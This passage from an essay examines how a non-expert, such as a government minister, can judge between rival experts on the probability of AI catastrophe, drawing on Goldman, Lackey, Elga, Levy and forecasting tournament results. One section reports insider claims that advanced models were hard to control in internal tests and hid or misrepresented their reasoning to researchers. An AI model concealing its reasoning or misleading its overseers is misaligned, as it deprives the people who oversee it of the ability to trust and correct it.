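- An expert has more true beliefs about a subject than most people. This is close to Goldman's definition and leads into the same circle. It also lets in the wrong people. A man who knew no mathematics but had a brilliant mathematician to answer all his questions could have a great many true mathematical beliefs without being an expert.
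- An expert can help a field advance. Mathematicians have helped biology advance without becoming biologists, and someone could invent a useful safety technique without being able to estimate the risk from AI.
- An expert can help novices by passing on true beliefs or knowledge. But some experts teach badly, and people who know little about a subject can still pass on a few truths.

Grundmann prefers to define experts by their evidence and reasoning. An expert has more relevant evidence than most people, reasons better with it, and as a result is competent enough in absolute terms. Many AI researchers and forecasters probably meet the comparative conditions, but absolute competence is harder to achieve, because someone can know more than other people and still know too little. Ballantyne's definition also requires enough evidence and skill to answer a field's questions reliably or responsibly,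 though it allows an expert to be wrong, as Isaac Newton sometimes was about physics.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein studied when experience produces this sort of competence. Kahneman was known for work on errors of judgement, and Klein for studying firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for clues to indicate what will happen, and people must have a chance to learn those regularities through long practice and good feedback. Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others.

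These conditions hold to different degrees along the chain. People who predict what the next AI models will be able to do find out within months whether they were right. Safety researchers get feedback on how current systems behave, though future ones may behave differently. People who study regulation can learn from past accidents. But nobody has had any practice at judging whether an AI disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, so confidence in that judgement has to come from explicit evidence and argument rather than from intuition trained by experience.

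The remaining disagreement may therefore come in large part from untrained intuition. Fileva suggests that when specialists refine their positions for years and still disagree, laypeople should treat those positions as a mixture of expert knowledge and intuitions about which nobody is an expert. That description fits the adversarial collaboration well.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

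Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but they think no past cases are similar enough to AI. The second is to combine past cases with theory, as astronomers do when they estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the frequency of small impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which a forecaster might support with a good track record.

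They argue that track records can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The two therefore differ on only about 1% of events, and luck on the rest hides the difference. With the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score.

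This number is so large mainly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their luck on the other 99% of questions would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So testing whether people exaggerate rare dangers is possible but laborious. But Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI catastrophe.

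Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government owes an explanation to people whose freedom it restricts, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't an explanation. Limits on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden the people and companies that would have used them. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk is negligible.

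One commenter on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently claim, as the essay does, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. This seems right, since both claims depend on judgements about the probability of catastrophe, which the essay says nobody can estimate. The commenter added that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

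*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), published before the essay, argues that anyone who wants to set aside an extreme risk needs a very strong case and must allow for the chance that they are mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on those who would restrict freedom. This disagreement is about which mistake is worse, so better forecasts wouldn't settle it.

Another commenter made a point that supports the essay. Forecasters can estimate the risk from asteroids without considering human precautions, but they can't do this for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. An estimate of AI risk therefore means little unless the forecaster says which precautions they assume. Saeri and colleagues partly solved this problem by asking for estimates both with current policies and with further safety measures.

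Breaking the estimate into steps answers some of the essay's criticisms. Forecasters can explain each step separately, and some steps have precedents, such as regulators' past responses to dangerous products. But the total is no better supported than its weakest step, and nobody knows enough to justify a figure as precise as 0.38%. Rough figures can still help show where people disagree and expose inconsistencies in their reasoning.

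### Experts as advisers

Some philosophers take widespread disagreement as a sign that a subject has no experts. Lackey sets out the argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. An expert must have knowledge, but when equally well-placed people disagree, none of them has a reason to prefer their own view. Each should then suspend judgement, and someone who ought to suspend judgement doesn't know the answer.

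Lackey describes two replies. The first uses Goldman's distinction between a field's main questions and secondary questions about the evidence and arguments. People can be experts on the arguments about AI catastrophe even if nobody knows its probability, and both sides of the adversarial collaboration gave much the same account of most of those arguments. The second is that someone may reliably give correct answers without knowing they are correct, so one side could be right despite the disagreement.

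That still leaves a novice unable to tell which side it is. Lackey thinks this is a serious problem only if people treat experts as authorities, whose word replaces all their own reasons. The usual argument for doing so is that mixing in one's own inferior judgement makes the result worse. For example, if a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, someone who always guesses green will be right 75% of the time, while someone who randomly guesses green 75% of the time and red otherwise will be right only 62.5% of the time. Lackey answers that people could do better still by following the expert except when the expert is obviously wrong, which they can notice only if they keep considering their own reasons.

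Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose statements are evidence for the listener to weigh, as a jury weighs expert testimony. Even a novice who can't tell which adviser is right can often tell who explains the issues clearly, answers objections and listens. Grundmann is less optimistic, because a quack may argue just as well as a real expert. An adviser with these qualities would help a minister understand the dispute over AI, but the minister couldn't tell from them whether the 3% or the 0.38% estimate was closer to the truth.

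Advisers must also be able to explain their advice. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer based only on the word of a trustworthy colleague, without having seen the test results. She knows the diagnosis but can't answer his questions about it, so Lackey thinks she shouldn't simply assert it as an expert. People who give a total probability of AI catastrophe are in a similar position for most of the chain. A minister who asks an AI safety researcher why an AI system might pursue harmful ends can expect a detailed answer. If the minister then asks why the researcher thinks governments would fail to stop the system, the researcher may have to repeat someone else's opinion or admit to guessing.

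## Can an outsider judge between rival experts?

A minister who has heard an AI safety researcher and a sceptic explain their estimates still has to decide how far to believe each of them. Goldman calls this the novice/2-expert problem, and compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can check intellectual experts in a similar way, and suggests five sources of evidence:

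1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals' views
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people qualified to rate experts, including the degrees and prizes they award
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that an outsider, such as a minister, can use to judge between rival experts, and thinks track record may be the best of them. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, but the minister can at least look for the other four: the arguments each expert makes, agreement from other experts, credentials, and signs of bias.

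Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, point out that Goldman doesn't explain how to combine the five sources and assumes novices are competent and unbiased. But people are more likely to accept a message that fits what they already believe. A minister who finds the danger from AI absurd may therefore find the sceptic more persuasive and better qualified.

### Arguments

Much of what experts say in a debate is "esoteric", meaning a novice can't tell whether it is true. But Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more about the subject. Goldman also warns that quick and polished answers may come from coaching. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine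 experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

In the dispute about AI, each side has had replies to the other's main arguments, including in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

A rule that favours whoever answers objections best probably helps the worried side in a long debate, even though it sounds neutral. AI safety researchers argue about the danger for a living, while many unworried machine learning researchers have hardly thought about it. Some sceptics also believe that long theoretical arguments about the future usually fail, whoever makes them. This gives them a reason to doubt the conclusion without rebutting each step, but they can look evasive when someone takes them through the steps. In a five-minute television debate, the rule might help the unworried side instead, because the case for concern takes longer to explain.

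### Counting heads

A view doesn't always become more credible as more experts agree with it. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers.

Goldman proves the point with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. Suppose a novice gives a claim a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and each expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent endorsement then triples the odds.

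| What the novice learns | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One expert endorses the claim | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| Three experts endorse it independently | 27 to 99 | 21.4% |
| One expert endorses it and two others copy | 3 to 99 | 2.9% |
| One expert endorses it and two others agree after partly checking | 6.75 to 99 | 6.4% |

In the last row, each of the two checkers is 1.5 times as likely to agree when the claim is true as when it is false.

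A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who follows a colleague 80% of the time, whether the colleague is right or wrong, adds no more than someone who always follows, which is nothing. A small group of people who think for themselves can therefore outweigh a much larger group who don't. Goldman wouldn't advise a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

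The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how experts formed their opinions should assume they formed them independently. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person or group, even if they don't influence each other. This is true of research on AI risk, where a few writers have shaped most of the arguments.

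Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle is true in general. He argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing, and he gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. One reason to agree with him is that followers choose whom to follow. If several good judges of scientists have decided to believe everything a certain scientist says, that is evidence that the scientist is reliable.

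Barnett's *Belief Dependence* offers a way to reconcile the two views. Suppose Chad concludes that Beth is good at logic, then copies her answer in a logic exam. His good opinion of her is a reason to trust her answer. But it would be just as good a reason if he had then fallen ill and missed the exam, so his copied answer adds no further reason. According to Barnett, an extra opinion is worthless if one could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions one already knew.

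By this test, a large following is some evidence for a leader when nobody knew in advance whether people would choose to follow. But the hundredth follower adds very little if they joined because of the first 99. Coady accepts that Goldman's principle is partly true, and uses economists' work on information cascades to show how. In a cascade, people copy others' choices instead of using their own evidence, so a few early choices can decide what everyone does.

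Open letters are vulnerable to this problem. Hundreds of prominent people signed the 2023 statement on AI risk, but a signature may reflect years of study, trust in a colleague or the famous names already on the list. A letter also doesn't show how many people refused to sign. Barnett's test suggests looking at who signed rather than how many did. A signature from someone who had dismissed the danger the year before is informative because it is surprising. An employee of the organisation that wrote the letter would be expected to sign, so that signature isn't informative. The same applies to letters from people who think the danger is exaggerated.

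Groups that share a reading list fall between independent thinkers and copyists. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, discusses two experts who each form a belief by reading the same new book. Each adds some support, because each used their own expertise to judge the book. But if the book contains the kind of mistake that readers with their training tend to miss, both will probably miss it.

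People can be dependent in this way even if they have never met and have read none of the same things. In one of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken from its strut, while one person, Dawn, judges it from its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say the chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, a bystander should think the two equally likely, because the millions all rely on a single method.

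AI safety researchers who all reason from instrumental convergence resemble the millions in the example, and so do superforecasters who all start from how rarely anything has killed a tenth of humanity. Neither group is as uniform as those millions, but its agreement is still weaker evidence than its size suggests. Participants in the 2022 tournament also discussed their forecasts in teams, which may have improved the final forecasts but made them less independent. The forecasts people made alone at the first stage are therefore better for counting how many experts hold each view.

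### Credentials

Goldman treats degrees and prizes as another form of agreement, because an institution gives them to people who have mastered the methods and accepted the claims it considers fundamental. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other researchers in the field think its holder understands the subject. It doesn't show that the holder can judge whether a government would contain a dangerous system, and no widely respected institution certifies that ability.

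Both sides could accept qualifications in machine learning as a sign of knowing how AI works, but an outsider can't use them to choose between Bengio and LeCun. Levy observes that lasting disputes usually have people with excellent credentials on both sides.

A fellowship in AI safety is more relevant to the question, but the people who award it mostly think the danger is serious, so it won't impress a sceptic. Even a long-established profession can have many credentials and little proven skill. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued this about mental health professionals.

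A minister might look instead at how often other researchers cite someone's work. Levy thinks citation counts are a good rough guide to esteem, but they can also be high because a group cites its own members and ignores dissenters. A novice would need to know the field well to tell which explanation was right.

### Interests

If a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the other, and nothing else to go on, Goldman says the novice should trust the second expert more. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of this difference may be because companies chose to study drugs they expected to do well, so it doesn't measure bias exactly. But it is large enough to be a good reason to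 check who paid for a study.

In the AI debate it is hard to find anyone without an interest, and most people have interests on both sides.

| Group | Possible motives for a high estimate | Possible motives for a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff | Danger makes their products sound powerful, and strict rules may keep out smaller rivals | Restrictions could reduce sales and the value of their shares |
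| Safety organisations | Donors may give more when the danger seems greater | Governments may stop listening to people who sound extreme |
| Critics of the idea that AI could be catastrophic | A public change of mind would attract attention | They have built reputations on scepticism, and some compete with safety researchers for funding |

Goldman worries most about a bias that affects a whole field. Researchers who need money may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and a novice who asks several of them will hear the same exaggeration from each. AI safety could have this problem, but so could the rest of AI research, much of which depends on companies for money and computing power.

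Discounting everyone's statements for their interests is neutral, but it reduces trust in all of the groups without showing which deserves the largest discount. Levy argues that a novice can't work this out. Climate scientists, for example, depend on grants and prestige, as their opponents point out, and one needs to understand how the science works to see why this distorts their conclusions less than oil money would.

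### Testimony against interest

A novice can learn more from a claim that goes against the speaker's interests. Suppose a campaigner would call an AI system dangerous 90% of the time if it was dangerous and 60% of the time if it wasn't. The campaigner's warning is then only one and a half times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it isn't. Suppose an employee of the company selling the system would give the same warning 30% of the time if it was dangerous and 3% of the time if it wasn't. The employee's warning is ten times as likely if the system is dangerous, so it is much stronger evidence, even though the employee would give it less often.

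In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described what looks like testimony of this kind. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies told the news site Axios that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or misled researchers about it. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit before safety.

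Employees of AI companies who worry about catastrophe deserve a hearing for two reasons. Some of them have seen unreleased models that outsiders can't examine. And if the companies took the most worried employees' advice, they would probably lose a great deal of money, some of which would otherwise go to their staff.

There are also reasons for caution:

- The sources are anonymous, so readers can't check what each of them stands to lose. Anonymity also makes speaking less costly, and the cost is what makes testimony against interest credible.
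- The two companies employ thousands of people. Two dozen sources can't show how common the worry is, and some of them may not be employees.
- Colleagues who discuss the same tests don't form their opinions independently.
- Some employees probably joined because they were already worried about AI, so a warning may fit their convictions even if it hurts their finances.
- A model that is too powerful to release sounds impressive to investors.

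The companies' replies gave the sources some support. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security. These statements also go against the companies' commercial interests, though a company can benefit from seeming responsible.

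The report is good evidence that people close to the most advanced systems find them hard to control. It should raise a novice's estimates of how likely an AI system is to pursue harmful ends and how likely a company's safeguards are to fail. But it provides very little evidence about whether such a failure would lead to a catastrophe, which the employees can judge no better than anyone else.

Both sides could agree to give extra weight to testimony that goes against the speaker's own interests, as long as the rule applies in both directions. An AI safety researcher who publicly concluded that the danger was small might lose funding and friends, and would deserve the same hearing as the employees. A novice may have to search harder for such researchers, because one who quietly stops worrying and changes jobs is less likely to make the news than one who raises the alarm.

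### Judging testimony without a consensus

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful about what ordinary people can do. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge scientific testimony by asking four questions:

- How expert is the speaker? Anderson ranks people from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and then leaders in the field itself.
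- Is the speaker honest? Warning signs include conflicts of interest, selective use of data and misrepresenting opponents.
- Does the speaker answer criticism? It is a bad sign if someone avoids peer review, or keeps repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it without responding to the refutation.
- Do the trustworthy experts agree? Evidence of this includes reviews of the published research, surveys of experts and reports by leading scientific bodies.

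Anderson tried these questions on climate change, using only the first few results of a web search, and they worked well. For example, she found a review of scientific papers in which 75% accepted that humans were changing the climate, 25% took no position and none disagreed.

The questions about honesty and criticism can also be useful in debates about AI. A novice can notice when someone keeps saying that people could simply switch off a dangerous system but never responds to the argument that the system might prevent them from doing so. They can also notice when someone keeps claiming that AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%, after hearing that the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment.

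The other two questions are harder to use. Anderson's ranking of experts only works if people agree which field is relevant. LeCun is a leader in machine learning, but if the relevant field is AI safety, Anderson's scheme would rank him well below many less famous people. Much of the debate takes place on blogs, forums and company websites, so a strict demand for peer review would exclude a lot of writing on both sides, including Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and many of the arguments it criticises.

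The question about agreement presupposes a consensus, and Anderson says laypeople do best to suspend judgement until one exists. Surveys of AI researchers show far less agreement than she found on climate change. She also says a survey should include only trustworthy experts, which brings back the problem of choosing them.

Suspending judgement may be sensible for a private citizen, but a government has to have some policy while it waits. It must either let companies go on training more powerful systems and accept whatever risk there is, or stop them and accept the resulting losses.

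### Disagreement between equals

Experts who disagree also have to judge each other. Philosophers call people "epistemic peers" if they are equally well placed to answer a question. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) uses the term in a specific sense, in which you count someone as a peer if you think the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken should you disagree. He defends the equal weight view, which holds that you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own.

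Elga's main argument concerns two friends who watch horse races and sometimes disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them, who at first thought they were equally good judges, could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After 100 disagreements, that friend could conclude, without ever having checked a result, that about 70 of their own verdicts had been right and that they were clearly the better judge. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that neither friend may favour their own verdict just because it is theirs.

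The view doesn't require people to take every answer seriously. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280, the first can be confident that the second has made a mistake. Even if they are usually equally good at arithmetic, both would expect, before doing the sum, that a ridiculous-looking answer would probably be wrong.

People have to judge a critic's reliability without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed question. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a critic by saying, "I am right about this, so people who disagree with me must be unreliable." A neutral criterion for choosing experts keeps a minister from dismissing critics in the same way.

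If AI specialists and superforecasters counted each other as peers, each group should have moved a long way towards the other during the 2022 tournament. Neither did, but that doesn't show they were unreasonable. Elga points out that it is hard to find independent grounds for judging someone's reliability when one disagreement is connected to many others. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann thinks Beth is usually wrong about such things. Ann could try to set these questions aside and judge Beth's reliability by, say, her skill at mathematics. But Ann's opinion about whether mathematical skill makes people better at ethics is part of her moral outlook too. Once she sets that aside as well, she has no definite opinion of Beth's reliability, so she can't use the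 equal weight view to decide how far to move towards Beth's position.

The dispute about AI has a similar problem. A worried researcher and a superforecaster could set aside their opinions about AI and look at the superforecaster's success in predicting elections, but they also disagree about whether that success is relevant.

Still, the two sides of the 2023 collaboration probably had more in common than Ann and Beth, since both expected very capable AI and understood most of each other's arguments. Elga says that people who agree on this much should often give each other's conclusions significant weight, and that most people defer to others much less than they should. On his view, both sides probably should have moved further than they did.

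Elga accepts that people will mostly defer to those who already agree with them on related questions, as both sides of the collaboration expected to do. This may be reasonable for each individual, but it lets two groups stay far apart for years. It also doesn't help a minister who has no opinions on the related questions. Elga explains how to use an opinion of someone's reliability but deliberately offers no method for forming one, because he thinks the method would differ for weather forecasters, dentists and gossipy neighbours.

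### Trusting without a test

Levy thinks philosophers should stop trying to solve Goldman's problem. He agrees that Goldman's criteria describe real differences between good and bad experts, but argues that novices can't apply them reliably in a lasting dispute. For instance, to check whether scientists agree too readily, a novice would need to know how much they ought to rely on each other. Scientists have to do so a great deal, and the right amount varies by field. Levy also reasons that if even experts are unreliable when they settle questions outside their own field, novices must be at least as unreliable.

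Levy argues that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities and scientific academies will trust the climate scientists they endorse, while someone who trusts other institutions will check credentials in the same way and end up believing climate sceptics. Telling the second person to check more carefully won't help, because their mistake was trusting the wrong institutions to begin with. Levy therefore advises novices to "trust well", though he admits this advice may not be very useful.

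Levy may be too pessimistic about small questions. A novice doesn't need to understand AI to find out that someone has misquoted a survey, or that half the signatories of a letter work for the same organisation. Goldman claimed only modest success for his criteria. But on the main question Levy's doubts seem justified, and AI is an even harder case than climate change. A minister who trusts universities can extend that trust to climate scientists and get a fairly clear answer. In AI, the same trust extends to both Bengio and LeCun, who disagree about the risk of catastrophe, so it doesn't give the minister a clear answer.

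Levy would change the conditions in which novices decide whom to trust, rather than train the novices themselves. When people began buying food from strangers, they could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, so laws and trade associations developed to take its place. He wants something similar for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and genuine experts are more visible than charlatans. But somebody would have to decide who the genuine experts were, and Levy recognises the danger of giving governments or companies that power.

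Some reforms would help without requiring anyone to decide this. Organisations that publish estimates of AI risk could say who funds them, and survey organisers could publish their rule for choosing whom to invite. Companies could promise that employees who raise safety concerns under their own names won't lose their jobs or shares. Outsiders could then find out how many people share the worries that Axios reported, what work they do and how much of the evidence they have seen themselves.

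## Does past forecasting accuracy show whom to trust?

A track record looks like the best neutral criterion for choosing experts, because a minister can use it without judging anyone's arguments, credentials or motives. Each group gives probabilities for events that could happen within the next few years, and the minister later checks which group came closest. The groups can agree on the questions and the scoring method before anyone knows whom the results will favour.

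The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event happens, someone who gave it 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 and someone who gave it 60% gets 0.16. An average over many questions is much better evidence of skill than a single penalty, because a forecaster can do well on one question by luck.

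### How superforecasters earned the name

In the 1980s, Philip Tetlock began collecting and scoring forecasts from people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. The 284 participants made tens of thousands of forecasts, which were on average little better than chance and worse than simple formulas that projected recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than other well-informed people. Without a record of a specialist's scored forecasts, a novice cannot know whether that specialist can predict anything, however confident they are.

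Some people did better than others, and Tetlock's next project looked for the best forecasters. From 2011 his team, the Good Judgment Project, competed in a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. The team recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate 2% each year "superforecasters". A smaller number have since qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

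Superforecasters mostly stayed unusually accurate over several years, which is good evidence of a real ability to forecast geopolitical events. Finishing in the top 2% once wouldn't prove skill, because if 5,000 people guessed at random, 100 of them would still finish there. But those 100 would probably fall back to average the next year. The 2022 tournament has begun to provide evidence about whether the superforecasters' ability extends to AI.

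### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-run questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them near the bottom 3% of participants.

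But individual participants didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. This makes the scores harder to use for choosing experts on catastrophe, because a formula that always predicts no change will score well until a catastrophe happens.

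The groups tied overall but differed greatly on AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
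| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. To see how much this should affect a minister's trust, suppose one group gave an event three times the probability that the other did. If the event happens, it is evidence in favour of the first group by 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios in the table gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but only if the four results were independent. They weren't, because the same improvements in language models contributed to all four. If they count as a single surprise, the evidence is only about 3 to 1.

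Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology and overestimated progress, though this time the superforecasters were closer. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

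In all of these cases the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. That helped their accuracy when a technology disappointed and hurt it when progress was faster than anyone expected. So the record doesn't show that either group has better judgement in general, and the two sides already disagree about whether AI is a field where caution about new technology makes forecasts more accurate.

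Participants' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. This may be because short-run skill has nothing to do with judging that risk, or because 38 questions are too few to separate skill from luck, especially among people whose scores were so similar. Either way, the results don't show that the best forecasters think AI is safe, or that they think it is dangerous.

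### Newer forecasts of AI progress

The superforecasters made their 2022 forecasts before ChatGPT was released, and may have learned from their mistakes since then. LEAP gives a more recent comparison.

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel members how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2030. Only one of the seven mathematical problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, had been solved. The median expert gave a probability of 20.4% and the median superforecaster 20.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the remaining six.

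Something with a 20% probability should happen one time in five, so this doesn't prove the forecasts were unreasonable. The prize's rules also make them hard to interpret. To award the prize, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a published solution, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, took this to mean that a "yes" by the end of 2027 was almost impossible, and gave it 2%. He gave 40% for 2030. When he learned how much lower the medians were, he suggested that the rules might explain the difference. The panel's 20% therefore combines doubts about AI with doubts about how quickly a committee would act. On the strict reading of the rules, the question can't have an official answer before late 2028.

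Still, some of the panel's written reasons were about AI itself, and these turned out to be too pessimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) quotes a mathematician on the panel who thought that current AI couldn't do this sort of creative work. Another expert cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June of that year that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. People with higher forecasts often relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one. Hassabis had an obvious commercial reason for optimism, and press reports linked his remark to a different problem, but his optimism was still a better guide than the specialists' doubts.

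The proof doesn't help a minister choose between the two groups, because their medians were almost identical. It is more useful for comparing individuals. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less, so a "yes" would favour the first quarter over the second by at least 5 to 1. If track records are useful here, they are probably more useful for choosing people than professions.

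Experts also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. So the jump was smaller than it looks, but AI still reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

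By the spring of 2026, superforecasters no longer looked more cautious than experts on every question. In 2025, LEAP asked its members how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040, using a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. It repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them.

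The same survey asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The definition required a commercially available system that could outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

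One set of forecasts from that survey can already be roughly checked. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a system can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened, the best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

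The measured horizon had therefore almost reached both forecasts with more than seven months of the year left. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon for 50% success doubled a little less than twice a year. If the horizon for 80% success kept up that pace after May, it would pass six hours by the end of December, well above both forecasts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that progress was fast and had become harder to measure. Both groups' forecasts were therefore probably too low again.

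A measured time horizon doesn't clearly show how far off forecasters were. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks alone can often make an estimate wrong by a factor of two in either direction, so it makes little sense to rank forecasters by whether they said 3.4 or 3.5 hours.

People who study AI for a living have made the same mistake. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the time horizon for 50% success would rise from about five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model released soon afterwards had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, though the true figure could have been from about 5 to 66 hours. With ten months of the year left, Cotra already thought the prediction was much too conservative.

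In 2022, the superforecasters who produced the 0.38% estimate expected much slower progress than AI has since made. Superforecasters have now raised their expectations of AI by more than experts have, and a superforecaster's old estimate of the risk has no special authority once they have changed their mind about the technology. A minister who trusts their judgement should therefore want to know what they think of the risk now.

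Superforecasters may not keep their advantage for long, either. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, by 2028. Good Judgment complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's short summary of that survey gives a very different impression from the full report. If AI systems do build up the best records, ministers will have the same trouble deciding whether those records are any evidence that the systems can forecast catastrophe.

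### Why rare events defeat scoring

Suppose a minister ignores the indirect evidence and waits to see whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. The specialists in the tournament gave this a 3% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 0.38%. If it doesn't happen, how much stronger is the case for trusting the superforecasters over the specialists?

1. On the specialists' view, the chance of no extinction was 97%.
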